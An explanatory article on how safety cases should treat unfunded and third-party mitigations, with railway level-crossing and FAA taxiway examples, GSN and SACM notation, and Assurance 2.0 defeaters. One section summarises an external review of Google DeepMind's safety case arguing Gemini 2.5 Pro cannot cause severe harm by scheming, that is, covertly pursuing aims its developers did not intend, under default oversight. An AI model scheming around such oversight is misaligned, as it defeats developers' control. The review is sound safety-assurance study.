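# Unfunded and third-party mitigations in safety cases

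## What is a safety case, and what are unfunded and third-party mitigations?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Companies that run nuclear plants, railways or petrochemical works write safety cases before big decisions, such as whether to open a plant or change how it runs. More recently, researchers have proposed safety cases for the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems.

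Nearly every safety case depends on mitigations, which are measures that make a harm less likely or less severe. Often these already work, such as an alarm that has been installed and recently tested, but some are unfunded, third-party or both. An unfunded mitigation is a planned measure for which no one has set aside money. A third-party mitigation is one that an organisation other than the author of the safety case must provide or maintain.

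### Claims, arguments and evidence

*The Purpose, Scope, and Content of Safety Cases* (2022), the Office for Nuclear Regulation's guide for inspectors of British nuclear sites, divides the reasoning in a safety case into claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement that can be true or false, for instance that nuclear fuel keeps its radioactive products contained in normal operation and in the faults that designers anticipate. Evidence is the facts that support the claim, such as test results, calculations and operating records. The argument explains why the evidence is enough to support the claim. A safety case often has layers of claims, with a broad one about the whole plant at the top and narrower ones about equipment and people below.

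*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) adds two parts, the objectives and the scope. The objectives define how safe the system must be. In the paper's sketch for an AI system, the risk becomes unacceptable when the yearly chance of an event that kills at least 1,000 people reaches one in ten million. The scope defines the conditions under which the argument holds, including which safety measures are in place. The safety case's author bears the burden of proof, since readers should assume that the system is unsafe until the argument convinces them otherwise.

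The organisation that develops or runs the system normally writes the case. In the British nuclear industry, the duty-holder, the body legally responsible for the safety of the activity, writes the case and is responsible for its quality. The regulator's inspectors then assess it. Buhl and colleagues describe a similar sequence for AI, in which the developer writes the case, an internal or external reviewer checks it, and a board of directors or a regulator decides. European railway rules divide the work differently. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013* (2013), an independent assessment body reports on a significant change to the railway, but the "proposer", usually the company that wants the change, gives the formal safety acceptance based on that report.

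Buhl and colleagues note that there is little empirical evidence on whether safety cases are effective, although most practitioners think they are. Charles Haddon-Cave, who investigated the 2006 loss of a British military aircraft and its 14 crew, complained that safety case authors tend to argue that a system is safe instead of asking what might make it unsafe. An author who does this has a reason to give every planned measure full credit.

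Planned measures have a proper place in a safety case. The Office for Nuclear Regulation accepts that at the concept stage a case is mostly a statement of intent, whereas a case for operation needs far more detail and evidence. Problems arise when statements about future measures remain unchanged in the document used to justify starting operation.

### A level crossing without its barriers

A level crossing is a place where a road or path crosses a railway at the same level. Britain's main lines have just under 5,800 of them, according to *Principles for managing level crossing safety* (2021) by the Office of Rail and Road, which regulates railway safety in Britain. The regulator says that the railway does not directly control all of the risk at a crossing. Road users and the road authority, the public body in charge of the road, also affect it.

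Suppose a railway wants to run more trains over a crossing that has warning lights but no barriers. (The figures here are invented.) The railway's engineers predict that, with the extra trains, the crossing would have 20 collisions per thousand years with the lights alone and 5 with both lights and barriers. The railway's own limit is 10. It expects the road authority to pay for the barriers, but the authority has not answered its letter.

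The basic terms apply to this crossing as follows:

- The **hazard**, a condition that could lead to an accident or other serious harm, is a vehicle on the track as a train approaches.
- The lights are a **mitigation in place**: they exist, they operate and tests have shown that they work. The barriers are a **planned mitigation**.
- The **credit** for the barriers is the reduction in risk that the author claims for them, here 15 collisions per thousand years.
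- The **residual risk** is the risk that remains once the author has counted the mitigations. With the barriers it is 5, but that figure is only a prediction. If the extra trains started tomorrow, the risk would be 20.

Real decisions are more complicated than this example, which uses a single limit. British law requires the railway to reduce risk so far as is reasonably practicable. The Office of Rail and Road explains that the courts treat a measure as reasonable unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk. A railway waiting for the road authority's money may therefore also have to explain why it does not buy the barriers itself.

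Vocabulary varies between industries. The *ATO SMS Manual* (2026), a US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) safety manual for air traffic staff, uses "control" for a means that currently reduces a hazard's causes or effects, and "mitigation" for any means of reducing the risk. The manual's "initial risk" takes into account only controls and documented assumptions, so the crossing's initial risk is 20. An author could not count the new barriers as an assumption either, because the FAA's definition of "assumption" excludes mitigations and desired outcomes. The European Commission uses "barrier" for any risk control measure outside the system under assessment, so the word covers an operating procedure as well as an arm that comes down across the road.

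### Commitment and ownership

Whether a planned mitigation is committed is a separate question from who owns it, though the two are easily confused. A mitigation is committed if its owner has agreed to it and has secured the money, date and approvals it needs. The owner is whichever organisation must provide the measure or keep it working. A railway can leave its own plans without a budget for years, so a measure that an outside supplier has signed a contract to provide may be more dependable than one that relies on the railway's next spending round.

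| | Committed or already in place | Not committed |
|---|---|---|
| **The railway owns it** | Brighter warning lights. The railway has approved and budgeted for the work and has booked the installation. | A detector for vehicles stuck on the track. The railway's engineers want one, but there is no money for it in any budget. |
| **Another organisation owns it** | Remote monitoring of the lights for faults. A supplier already provides it under contract. | The new barriers. The railway expects the road authority to pay, and the road authority has agreed to nothing. |

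The detector is unfunded but not third-party, and the railway's directors could fund it at their next meeting. They cannot make that decision for the barriers. The supplier's monitoring is third-party and already in place, though it could stop if the contract lapsed or the supplier failed. For such arrangements, the European Commission requires the proposer to ensure that the risks its suppliers introduce are also managed, and allows it to use contracts to bring suppliers into the process. The proposer's hazard record, which lists each hazard and its related measures, must also identify the organisation that has to manage each hazard.

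It is not always obvious who owns a mitigation. According to the Office of Rail and Road, the railway in Britain operates, maintains and renews the crossing, while the highway authority has safety duties on the road approaches. Section 123 of the *Transport Act 1968* allows, but does not require, a highway authority to contribute to the cost of barriers and lights. The railway would operate the barriers once they were installed, but until then they are a third-party mitigation, because the railway cannot install them without another organisation's money.

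A safety measure can look well advanced without being committed. In February 2022, Missouri's transportation department listed a crossing near the town of Mendon for improvement in its state rail plan. According to KCUR's *Rural Missouri crossing where Amtrak struck truck was slated for improvements* (2022), the department put the cost at $400,000, probably for lights, gates and roadwork, with $325,000 to come from federal funds and $75,000 from a state account. But the department, the railroad company and the county had not yet agreed on a solution and a schedule, and Claims Journal (2023) reported that the project had not received its funding. On 27 June 2022, a passenger train hit a dump truck on the crossing at 87 miles per hour. The US National Transportation Safety Board's (NTSB) *Grade Crossing Collision Between MS Contracting LLC Dump Truck and Amtrak Passenger Train* (2023) reports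 that four people died and 146 went to hospital.

The missing gates alone do not explain the collision. The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the truck driver's failure, for unknown reasons, to stop at a stop sign. It named the crossing's design as a contributing factor because the steep approach made it hard for heavy trucks to stop and the road's angle made trains hard to see. Federal rules did not require lights or gates on that class of track. The Mendon example also involves a public works list rather than a formal safety case. Still, an author who read the list that spring and wrote "gates planned" would have been accurate but would have misled most readers.

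Funding a mitigation also doesn't guarantee that anyone will put it in place. After a commuter train hit an SUV at a crossing in Valhalla, New York, killing six people, NBC New York's *Extra Flashing Lights to Improve Safety at Deadly Metro-North Crossing Were Planned* described state records obtained by the Associated Press. In 2009 officials had set aside $126,000 for safety work at the crossing, including a third set of flashing lights, but nobody ever installed the lights.

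Approvals also differ in strength. According to the Office of Rail and Road, the Secretary of State for Transport can make an order specifying the protection at a particular crossing in Britain, and failure to comply is a criminal offence. An author can rely much more on an order that requires barriers than on a letter supporting them.

### Three ways to count a planned mitigation

The author of the railway's safety case can treat the barriers in one of three ways.

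1. **No credit until the measure is in place.** The risk stays at 20, over the limit of 10, and the railway cannot justify the extra trains. This rule is easy to check. It is also blunt, since barriers on order for next month count for no more than barriers that somebody once mentioned in a meeting.
2. **Partial credit.** The author claims some of the reduction and gives up the rest as a discount, to allow for the chance that the barriers come late, come weakened or never come. With half the credit the figure is 12.5 and the case fails; with three quarters it is 8.75 and the case passes. A great deal then depends on who picks the fraction, and on what grounds.
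3. **Full credit subject to a condition.** The author claims all 15, but the case holds only once the barriers work. Until then the railway keeps to the old timetable or adopts an interim measure, a temporary restriction or safeguard such as a lower speed limit. US practice has a rule of this type. The TEAM Conference's *Multimodal Funding and Project Delivery* (2023), a set of slides on transport funding, includes a requirement that a crossing stay closed to unrestricted traffic until adequate warning devices are there and working properly.

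If everyone respects the condition, the third treatment keeps the extra trains off the crossing for as long as the first does. The two differ if someone waives or forgets the condition, because under the third the railway then has an approved safety case and a new timetable but no barriers.

The choice of treatment matters because a decision to operate can rest on something nobody has promised, even when everyone is honest. The Office for Nuclear Regulation lists several ways this can happen among the common problems its inspectors find: authors defer a problem to an action plan with uncertain timescales, treat an unsupported early assumption as fact in later sections, or rely on external services without referencing the evidence for them. At the crossing, an engineer might write that the road authority will provide barriers, and a colleague might shorten this in the summary to "barriers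 reduce the risk to 5". The director who signs has accepted 5 collisions per thousand years, but the risk is 20 when the extra trains start running, and the road authority may not know that anyone was counting on the barriers.

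## How should the argument mark a mitigation that is not yet secured?

The argument should present an unsecured mitigation as a claim that still needs support, and the claim should name the organisation that has to act. This is difficult in ordinary prose, because the summary line "barriers reduce the risk to 5" seems complete even if nobody has promised to provide the barriers. Authors can make such gaps visible by drawing the argument as a diagram with a different shape for each kind of statement.

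### Goal Structuring Notation

Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) is a widely used way to draw a safety case. Researchers at the University of York devised it in the early 1990s, and a working group of the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British professional network, now maintains it. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) defines these elements, among others:

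- **Goal** (a rectangle): a claim, written as a full sentence.
- **Strategy** (a parallelogram): a short note on how the goals below support the goal above, such as "argue over each hazard in turn".
- **Solution** (a circle): a reference to a piece of evidence, such as a test report.
- **Context**: background that the reader needs to interpret a claim, such as a drawing of the crossing.
- **Assumption** (an oval marked "A"): an "intentionally unsubstantiated statement".
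- **Undeveloped goal** (a rectangle with a hollow diamond beneath it): a claim that the author has deliberately left without a supporting argument.

Solid-headed arrows run down from a goal to whatever supports it, and hollow-headed arrows run sideways to context and assumptions. The rules allow evidence beneath a goal but not beneath an assumption, so if a barrier is recorded as an assumption, no evidence can be placed beneath it.

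### The barriers as an assumption

An author who treats the barriers as an assumption might draw this:

- **Goal 1.** With the extra trains, the crossing has at most 10 collisions per thousand years.
  - **Assumption 1** (beside Goal 1). The road authority will pay for barriers.
  - **Goal 2** (beneath Goal 1). With lights and barriers, the rate is 5.
    - **Solution 1.** The engineers' risk calculation.

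This argument looks finished to a reviewer because Goal 2 ends in a calculation, Goal 1 rests on Goal 2, and there are no diamonds. The oval does show that something lacks support, but in a real case it may be one of dozens. An assumption covers the whole argument beneath it and need not be repeated there, so if the diagram runs over many sheets, an engineer who checks the collision calculation may never see the sheet with the oval. The basic notation also has no place for the most telling evidence, the unanswered letter.

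Putting the barriers in a context element would make it even harder to see that they are not yet secured. If the context is "crossing layout, with lights and barriers", the barriers look like part of the crossing. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group lists a similar common error, in which an author records an unproven statement about the system as context instead of as an assumption.

Calling the barriers an assumption is an error, even with the right symbol. The FAA's 2026 manual uses the word only for the presumed condition of a system, such as peak traffic or closed runways, and excludes mitigations and desired outcomes. The barriers belong in the manual's separate category of "safety requirements", which covers planned or proposed ways to reduce risk. Safety requirements have their own sign-off rules, and the manual tells staff not to list them as controls.

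GSN defines an assumption more loosely, as an "intentionally unsubstantiated statement". The barriers fit that definition, so the diagram above can follow every rule of the notation and still mislead. A practical test is whether somebody would have to spend money or do work to make the statement true. "Road traffic stays at last year's level" is an assumption, because it describes conditions the railway expects. "The road authority will pay for barriers" is not an assumption by this test, because it depends on the road authority spending money.

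An author who lists the barriers as an assumption still claims full credit for them, and nobody has the task of finding evidence for them. Every argument has to assume something, though, and a listed assumption at least discloses the gap, which makes it better than a misleading context element.

### The barriers as an undeveloped goal

If the barriers are a goal, the author has to support them or show that the support is missing. The working group also wants each goal to contain only one claim, so "the barriers are funded and working" has to become several goals:

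- **Goal 1.** With the extra trains, the crossing has at most 10 collisions per thousand years.
  - **Goal 2.** With lights and barriers, the rate is 5. (Solution: the engineers' calculation.)
  - **Goal 3.** The crossing has working barriers before the extra trains start.
    - **Goal 4.** The road authority has agreed to pay. *Undeveloped.*
    - **Goal 5.** The road authority has set aside the money. *Undeveloped.*
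    - **Goal 6.** The railway has the approvals it needs to build. *Undeveloped.*
    - **Goal 7.** The railway has booked the installation for a date before the extra trains start. *Undeveloped.*
    - **Goal 8.** Tests show that the barriers work. *Undeveloped.*

A reviewer can now see five diamonds, one for each of Goals 4 to 8. Goals 4 to 7 must be met for the mitigation to count as committed, and Goal 8 must also be met for it to count as in place. If the road authority signs an agreement, one diamond disappears and four remain.

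The diamond looks the same beneath a test report that an engineer will finish on Friday as it does beneath barriers that nobody has agreed to buy. It also doesn't show who has to act. Because a goal is a full sentence, the author can make the responsible organisation its subject, writing "the road authority has set aside the money" rather than "funding is available". Goal 7 refers to a date rather than using "timely", which the working group lists among words that mean almost nothing until the author defines them.

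The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Assurance Case Guidance* (2021) calls unsupported claims in an early safety case "aspirational claims" and accepts them as a way to show that the author has a plan for finding support. Such a case may be logically valid, but it is not yet sound. The guidance also asks for critical review, so that gathering evidence doesn't become a search for whatever confirms the claim.

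Under the GSN standard, if the evidence never arrives, the author should weaken the claim until it fits the evidence, then work back up the diagram and check every claim that depended on it. At the crossing, the strongest claim the railway can make today is that it has asked the road authority to pay. That claim does not support Goal 3. Without Goal 3, the figure of 5 no longer applies, the rate goes back to 20 and Goal 1 fails.

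### The barriers as a goal in the road authority's own case

GSN also has a modular form for arguments that several teams or organisations write separately. Each argument is a module. One module can cite a claim from another by means of an "away goal", a box that repeats the claim word for word and names the module it comes from. If the road authority had a safety case of its own, the railway could replace Goals 4 to 8 with a citation:

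- **Goal 3.** The crossing has working barriers before the extra trains start.
  - **Away goal** (from the road authority's case). Barriers at the crossing are working by 1 March.

The reviewer can see who owns the claim and where to find the argument for it. The railway cannot add its own supporting argument beneath the away goal, because that is the road authority's job. But by citing the claim, the railway also asserts that the two arguments have consistent contexts, which may not be true. If the new timetable starts in December, barriers that work by 1 March will be about three months late. The road authority might also have planned its barriers for the present number of trains.

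In GSN, a "contract" between modules is the place to check this. It is a table or a short argument that shows how a goal in one module supports a goal in another and why their contexts agree. The name is unfortunate, since a GSN contract is not a legal agreement and obliges nobody to pay for anything. (Whether a legal agreement can move responsibility for a hazard is a separate matter.)

An away goal copies the wording of a claim, but the reviewer has to open the other module to find out whether any evidence supports it. The railway's diagram could look complete while the road authority's version of the same goal has a diamond beneath it. The more basic problem at the invented crossing is that the road authority has agreed to nothing, so an away goal would attribute to it a claim it has not made.

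The notation has a marker for this situation, "to be supported by contract". It means that the author intends to get support from another module but has not yet identified the contract. A module's published interface, the summary that other organisations see, by default lists every goal with this marker. The railway would have a list of what it needs from others and could send the relevant lines to the road authority.

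### Six states for a claim

Software that stores safety cases needs to record these differences as data. The Object Management Group (OMG), a software standards body, publishes a standard format for this, the *Structured Assurance Case Metamodel* (2026). The current formal version is 2.3, from October 2023, and a beta of version 2.4 came out in September 2026. Version 2.3 allows six states for a claim, the same six as version 2.1.

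| State | Meaning | Example at the crossing |
|---|---|---|
| **asserted** | The author puts the claim forward as true. This is the default. | "The warning lights work." |
| **needsSupport** | The author has yet to provide further argument or evidence. | "The road authority has set aside the money." |
| **assumed** | The author takes the claim as true without supporting it. | "Road traffic stays at last year's level." |
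| **axiomatic** | The author regards the claim as true in itself, with no need for argument. | "A train cannot hit a vehicle that is not on the track." |
| **defeated** | Counter-evidence or a counter-argument has overturned the claim. | "The road authority will pay", after it refuses in writing. |
| **asCited** | The claim takes its state from the claim that it cites. | The railway's copy of a claim in the road authority's case. |

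The last state addresses the weakness of the away goal. If the road authority's claim is "needsSupport", the railway's copy should be too, so a reviewer who looks only at the railway's case would see the gap.

The default is less helpful. If an author types "the crossing has working barriers" and changes no settings, the claim is marked as asserted. OMG expects an argument to follow an asserted claim, but the label alone doesn't show whether one is there, so the reviewer must look for missing links.

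All six states describe the argument, not the mitigation, so "needsSupport" has the same limits as the diamond. In version 2.1, OMG provides "tagged values", simple labels that authors can attach to any element to record the missing facts. For the barriers, these could be "owner: road authority", "money: none" and "next decision: February budget".

Translation between the two standards may also change. OMG's *Mappings from existing industrial notations for assurance cases*, a draft annex for version 2.4, turns a GSN assumption into an "assumed" claim but records GSN's diamond as a separate yes-or-no property, "needsDevelopment". A railway that moves its case from one program to another should check that the diamonds have carried over.

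### A branch that works without the barriers

Marking the barriers correctly does not make the crossing safer, and with five diamonds in the argument the railway still cannot justify its extra trains. The railway can, however, add a fallback, a branch of the argument that holds even if the barriers are never installed.

The obvious way to draw a fallback is to put two branches under Goal 1, one with barriers and one without, and let the reader accept whichever holds. GSN does not work like that. When a goal has two branches, the standard treats both as necessary. There is a symbol for "one of these", but it belongs to reusable templates, and authors should normally replace it before they deliver the final argument. The fallback therefore has to be written so that both branches are true together, and the simplest way is to divide the argument by time:

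- **Goal 1.** At all times, the crossing has at most 10 collisions per thousand years.
  - **Strategy 1.** Argue separately for the periods before and after the barriers work.
  - **Goal 2.** With the present timetable and the lights alone, the rate is 9. (Solution: collision records and the engineers' calculation.)
  - **Goal 3.** With the extra trains, lights and barriers, the rate is 5. (Solution: the engineers' calculation.)
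  - **Goal 4.** The railway will not start the extra trains until tests show that the barriers work. (Solution: a signed operating rule.)

The figure of 9 is invented, like the others. The railway can support all of these goals today without hearing from the road authority, because Goal 3 now describes what the barriers would do and no longer depends on their being installed. If the authority never pays, the old timetable remains in force and the crossing stays within its limit. The diamonds have moved to the business plan, where they affect when the railway can sell more tickets.

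The argument now depends mostly on Goal 4, the condition that somebody might waive or forget. A reviewer should ask who can change the operating rule and whether that person would have to reopen the safety case first. The fallback of keeping the old timetable also requires Goal 2 to be true. If the present rate were 12, the crossing would already be over its limit.

### Defeaters

A defeater is a recorded reason why a claim or a step in an argument might fail. Defeaters are an important part of Assurance 2.0, Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby's method for writing and examining safety cases. Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026) write in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind’s Scheming Inability Safety Case* that the method aims for "indefeasible" confidence, meaning that no remaining credible doubt could change the conclusion.

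Suppose the road authority replies that it intends to pay. The railway adds the goal "the road authority will pay for the barriers" and attaches the reply as evidence. An obvious defeater is "the funder withdraws", perhaps after an election or a budget cut. GSN can show this as a challenge, using a dashed arrow from the defeater to the part of the argument it calls into question.

The challenge should point at the link between the authority's letter and the goal, because the doubtful step is the one from "intends to pay" to "will pay". The letter is genuine, and the authority meant what it wrote. The SCSC group warns that people often challenge a piece of evidence when the real problem is what the author has inferred from it.

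The railway can then answer the challenge with its own evidence. A funding agreement that the authority cannot cancel would be good evidence, and money already in the railway's account would be better. A second letter repeating the first would add very little. If the authority cuts the money, the reviewer crosses out the goal to mark it as defeated. Until the railway answers the challenge or the authority cuts the money, the doubt stays on the diagram, where the director who signs can see it. In the version with the fallback branch, losing the money would delay the extra trains, but the safety claim would still hold.

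Under Assurance 2.0, a case cannot reach indefeasible confidence if it depends on money that a public body has only said it intends to provide, because that body could plausibly change its mind. Partial credit instead counts the planned mitigation at a discount. An author who wants to use both methods would have to claim only the discounted figure and defend the discount against defeaters.

### An outside review of an AI safety case

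Barrett and colleagues applied Assurance 2.0 to a safety case that Google DeepMind published in 2025 for its AI model Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the case, DeepMind claims that the model cannot cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. DeepMind argues that a scheming model would need both the stealth of a highly skilled human and awareness of its own situation, and that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of them. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the case for three months.

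Part of this argument depends on the company's ordinary oversight of its staff as a mitigation. The case includes the claim that humans under "default oversight" cannot cause severe harm, and the inference that an AI under comparable oversight would need exceptional stealth to do so. The evidence for the claim is labelled "threat modelling and examples". Barrett and colleagues looked for both but found only a short paragraph of reasoning by analogy.

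They also found counterexamples to the broad claim that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In August 2012, a bad software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. In both cases, ordinary controls failed to stop a single harmful change, so no stealth was needed. Both were accidents, so they provide little evidence of how well oversight catches deliberate sabotage.

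The reviewers had as much trouble with the scope as with the premises. They could not tell whether "the model" included guardrails and tools, which oversight applied to its users, or whether "internal deployment" extended to all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. A reader cannot decide how much credit a guardrail deserves without knowing whether it is part of the system. The case also left "severe harm" undefined, so the reviewers had to choose their own thresholds, such as losses above $1 billion from a single incident.

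Barrett and colleagues still praised the case as unusually explicit about its structure and some of its possible defeaters. They could not establish whether Google DeepMind had used it to decide on deployment or written it only as research.

### Do diagrams help reviewers find weak assumptions?

The GSN standard says the notation's key benefit is better comprehension, but it cites no study for this. It supports the claim with an illustration in which a reader of a sample diagram notices an unexplained choice of reliability levels and asks for a justification.

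The Google DeepMind review is better evidence, because the reviewers found real weaknesses and said the structured method helped them do so. The label "threat modelling and examples" gave them something definite to look for, which a prose paragraph might not have done. But there was no comparison group working from prose alone, and each reviewer had already read the paper and listed concerns before the structured work began. One of the reviewers, Bloomfield, had helped create Assurance 2.0. The review makes it plausible that structure helps, but it doesn't show how much the notation contributed compared with four person-months of careful reading.

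The main objection to diagrams is that a tidy one can create false confidence. A diagram looks complete when every branch ends in a circle, whatever the circles refer to. OMG notes that putting an argument in its format does not imply that the argument is complete, valid or correct. The international standard for assurance cases, ISO/IEC's *Systems and software engineering*, sets requirements for a case's structure and for the existence of its contents, but not for their quality. The railway's first diagram, with the barriers in an oval, could contain every part that such a standard requires.

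A diagram does let a reviewer quickly cross out every assumption or context statement that somebody would have to pay for or carry out, and see whether the top goal still holds. In the railway's first diagram, this removes Assumption 1, and the rate returns to 20.

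## What must be in place before a planned mitigation counts?

A diagram can show that nobody has promised to provide the barriers, but not what kind of promise would be enough. Under the FAA's detailed rules for US air traffic, a planned measure can count towards the predicted risk once a manager who is able to fund it has signed for it. The change that relies on the measure still cannot start until the measure is in place.

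The rules, in the July 2026 edition of the agency's safety manual, cover changes to the national airspace system, such as moving a control tower, redrawing a route or switching off a radio beacon. The system includes the country's airspace, airports, equipment, procedures and staff. If a change might create a hazard, a panel of specialists fills in a worksheet for each hazard, and managers use the worksheets to decide whether the change can go ahead.

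### Controls, safety requirements and safety recommendations

The manual has a separate category for each stage a measure can reach.

A **control** is a measure that already reduces the risk. It must be part of the operating airspace system and must have been shown to work. The panel has to justify each control with data or reasoning. For example, if the control is a written order, the panel cites the exact version and paragraph.

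A **safety requirement**, which is a planned mitigation, can earn credit only in the forecast of the risk after the change. The FAA treats it as a control only after monitoring has shown that the change performs as predicted, which is also when the change becomes part of the operating system. Until then, a warning system is still a safety requirement, even if it has been installed and switched on.

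A **safety recommendation** earns no credit, because the panel must leave it out of the forecast. The panel may write one into the safety document to record a good idea that has no sponsor, and nobody has to endorse it. The term can mislead, because the manual also calls the panel's safety requirements "recommendations" until managers have approved them. The signature is therefore a more reliable guide than the label to whether a mitigation counts.

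Under these rules, the railway in the earlier example could not take credit for its barriers, because the road authority hasn't answered the letter and so hasn't signed.

### Four figures for one risk

The FAA rates a risk by combining the severity of a harmful effect with how often it is likely to happen. The result is high, medium or low. High risk is unacceptable, and a change cannot go ahead until its planned measures bring the risk down to medium or low. The manual gives the same hazard up to four ratings over the life of a change:

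| Rating | What it takes into account |
|---|---|
| **Initial risk** | Controls and documented assumptions only |
| **Predicted residual risk** | Controls plus the safety requirements, assuming that people carry them all out and that they work |
| **Current risk** | What monitoring shows at present, updated at each monitoring interval |
| **Residual risk** | The level that a completed monitoring plan has verified |

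The FAA uses "residual risk" only for a risk level that somebody has checked, which is a narrower meaning than in the level crossing example. Anyone comparing an air traffic document with another industry's safety case should find out which meaning applies in each.

The manager accepts the risk before the change, based on the predicted risk level. If the worksheet contains no safety requirements, the predicted risk should equal the initial risk, since nothing new will reduce it.

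### Who signs, and when the measure must exist

Each organisation responsible for a safety requirement must sign a commitment to carry out the measure as the safety document describes it. The signer must be a manager who can fund it and ensure that it happens.

When an organisation outside the FAA owns the measure, that organisation's signature must be on file in either the safety document or a separate memorandum. The "change proponent", the person or office that wants the change, must then follow up on progress. The manual states the funding test as a general rule and does not repeat it for outside organisations, but a careful proponent would still ask whether the person signing the memorandum controls the money.

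The timing rule is stricter, requiring everything in the signed worksheet that managers have approved for implementation to be in place before or at the same time as the change, even when the risk is only medium or low. The responsible organisation must also record objective evidence, from observation, measurement, testing or similar means, that it has carried out each measure. A progress report of "on track" would not be enough.

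An official then accepts the risk on behalf of the organisation that will use the new equipment or procedure. This requires signatures for the safety requirements, a way to check the predicted risk, and a monitoring plan that the official agrees to follow. Approving the safety document is a separate step that confirms the analysis followed the rules, but doesn't accept the risk or authorise the change.

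This procedure is a version of the third treatment described for the level crossing, full credit subject to a condition.

### A taxiway across a runway

In this invented example, an airport wants to open a taxiway that crosses an active runway. The hazard is an aircraft entering the runway without permission while another is taking off. The worst credible effect is a fatal collision, which the FAA classifies as catastrophic.

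The risk of a catastrophic effect stays high unless its expected rate is below one in a billion operations. Even then, the risk remains high if a single failure, or one fault that disables several defences at once, could cause the accident. This example assumes that the taxiway meets this second condition.

With the controls already in place, the panel expects 40 collisions per billion crossings. It identifies three measures that could reduce the rate:

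- **A new procedure.** A second controller confirms that the runway is clear before each crossing. The tower manager can write the procedure, train the staff and pay for the extra shifts. The panel expects it to cut the rate to a tenth.
- **A radar upgrade.** The system warns controllers when an aircraft passes the stop line. An FAA equipment office at headquarters would have to buy it and is waiting for a budget. This would also cut the rate to a tenth.
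- **Painted markings.** Large signs on the taxiway surface warn pilots that a runway is ahead. The airport operator, an outside organisation, would have to paint them. They would cut the rate to a fifth.

| Measures counted | Collisions per billion crossings | Risk level |
|---|---|---|
| None (initial risk) | 40 | High |
| Procedure | 4 | High |
| Procedure and markings | 0.8 | Medium |
| Procedure and radar | 0.4 | Medium |
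| All three | 0.08 | Medium |

The combined figures come from multiplying the reductions together, which is valid only if the measures fail independently. Fog could hide the paint from the pilot and the runway from the second controller at the same time, which would make the true rate worse than the rate in the table. A real panel would have to test for independence before relying on any of the combined figures.

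At the moment, only the procedure can count, because the tower manager is the only person who is both ready to sign and able to carry out the measure. That leaves a risk of 4 collisions per billion crossings, which is still high, so the taxiway stays closed. Counting all three measures would give a comfortably low 0.08, but nobody could properly accept that figure without the other two signatures.

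Painting the markings is probably the quickest way forward. If a manager at the airport operator signs a memorandum, the panel can count the markings and the predicted rate falls to 0.8. Because the hazard began as high risk, the FAA's independent air traffic safety oversight service must also approve the means of reducing it. The taxiway can open once the procedure is in force, the markings are painted and there is evidence of both. Until then, aircraft cannot cross, even if the memorandum has been signed.

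The radar is harder because the tower manager cannot sign for it, since the money would come from headquarters. An official there with authority over the equipment budget could sign, but the taxiway would then have to wait for the radar, even though the procedure and the markings were enough to reduce the risk to medium. If the radar has no delivery date, the sensible course is to record it as a safety recommendation or mark it as not planned for implementation, and to take no credit for it.

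This gives proponents a reason to promise only what they can deliver on time. But a useful measure that is slow to deliver may be left off the binding list, because including it would delay the opening. Once the taxiway is in use, the radar office loses one of its better arguments for funding.

### When somebody drops a measure

Suppose the airport operator signs, the managers accept the risk, and the operator then postpones all its painting until next summer. The FAA sets out what has to happen:

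1. Somebody contacts the people who attended the panel and asks whether the loss affects the predicted risk, the performance targets or the monitoring plan.
2. If it does, the panel meets again, in person or remotely, and revises the safety document. The revision must explain why the measure will not go ahead.
3. If a panel member objects to dropping the measure or to the new figures, the document must include the objection.
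4. The revised document needs new approval and risk acceptance signatures.

At the taxiway, the predicted rate rises from 0.8 back to 4 and the risk is high again. No manager may accept it, so the taxiway stays closed. If the radar had been funded and operating by then, the panel could count it in place of the paint, at 0.4, and the managers could sign again.

A safety document needs new signatures whenever someone adds, changes or removes a safety requirement, even if the risk level stays the same. Clarifying the wording of a measure doesn't require new signatures. Suppose the signed worksheet had included all three measures and someone then removed the markings. The predicted rate would rise from 0.08 to 0.4, which is still medium, but the managers would have to accept the higher figure explicitly. This prevents people from removing measures one at a time while keeping the original signature.

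The protection continues after the change becomes part of the operating system. Anyone who then wants to alter or remove one of its safety requirements must carry out a new risk assessment.

### Where the rules could fail

The predicted residual risk is not adjusted for the chance that measures are late or missing. The panel writes 0.8 whether the airport operator has booked a painting crew or has not even bought the paint. Almost all the protection against late or missing measures therefore comes from the signatures and the timing rule, and a reviewer should spend more time on those than on the exact risk figure.

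Under the signature rule, a measure can have a valid signature without being committed, because the manager must be able to fund it but need not have set the money aside. A headquarters official could sign for the radar in good faith in March and lose the budget in September. The worksheet would give little warning of this, since it has entries for the responsible organisation, a contact person and whether anyone plans to carry out the measure, but none for the budget or the delivery date.

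The FAA also makes an exception for equipment programmes. It doesn't ask for a separate signature if a safety requirement already appears in the programme's approved requirements document. This avoids duplicate paperwork, and a formal requirement may bind a programme more firmly than a memo would. But nobody has to confirm, at the time of the safety decision, that the item is still funded.

The timing rule makes up for most of this. If the radar funding disappears, the mistake delays the change instead of killing people. But the official accountable for ensuring that the approved measures are in place represents the organisation that will use the change, and may be under pressure to open the taxiway. The phrase "in conjunction with" is also somewhat ambiguous, since a manager might claim that it covers paint due a week after the opening. A safety case author can remove the ambiguity by naming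 the evidence that must exist before the first aircraft crosses.

The tracking system may not detect that a taxiway opened before all its safety requirements were in place. The proponent enters a monitoring start date, which should fall after they are all in place, and that date triggers automatic reminders about monitoring. If the taxiway opened early and one measure was never put in place, the proponent might never enter a date, and the reminders would not start.

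With 50,000 crossings a year and a rate of 0.8 collisions per billion crossings, the airport would expect one collision every 25,000 years, so a few years of monitoring without one would prove almost nothing. The FAA tells panels to track less severe events instead. Here, the airport could count aircraft that pass the stop line without permission. A fall in that number would be good evidence that the markings and the procedure work, though the panel would still need its model to estimate collisions from stop-line errors.

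If monitoring shows that the risk is worse than predicted, the panel can meet again to look for more measures, or the official who accepted the risk may adopt the current level as the new prediction, with a revised document and new signatures. The manual rules out the second option when the current risk is high. At lower risk levels, a measure that reduces risk less than predicted can be accepted without anyone having to improve it.

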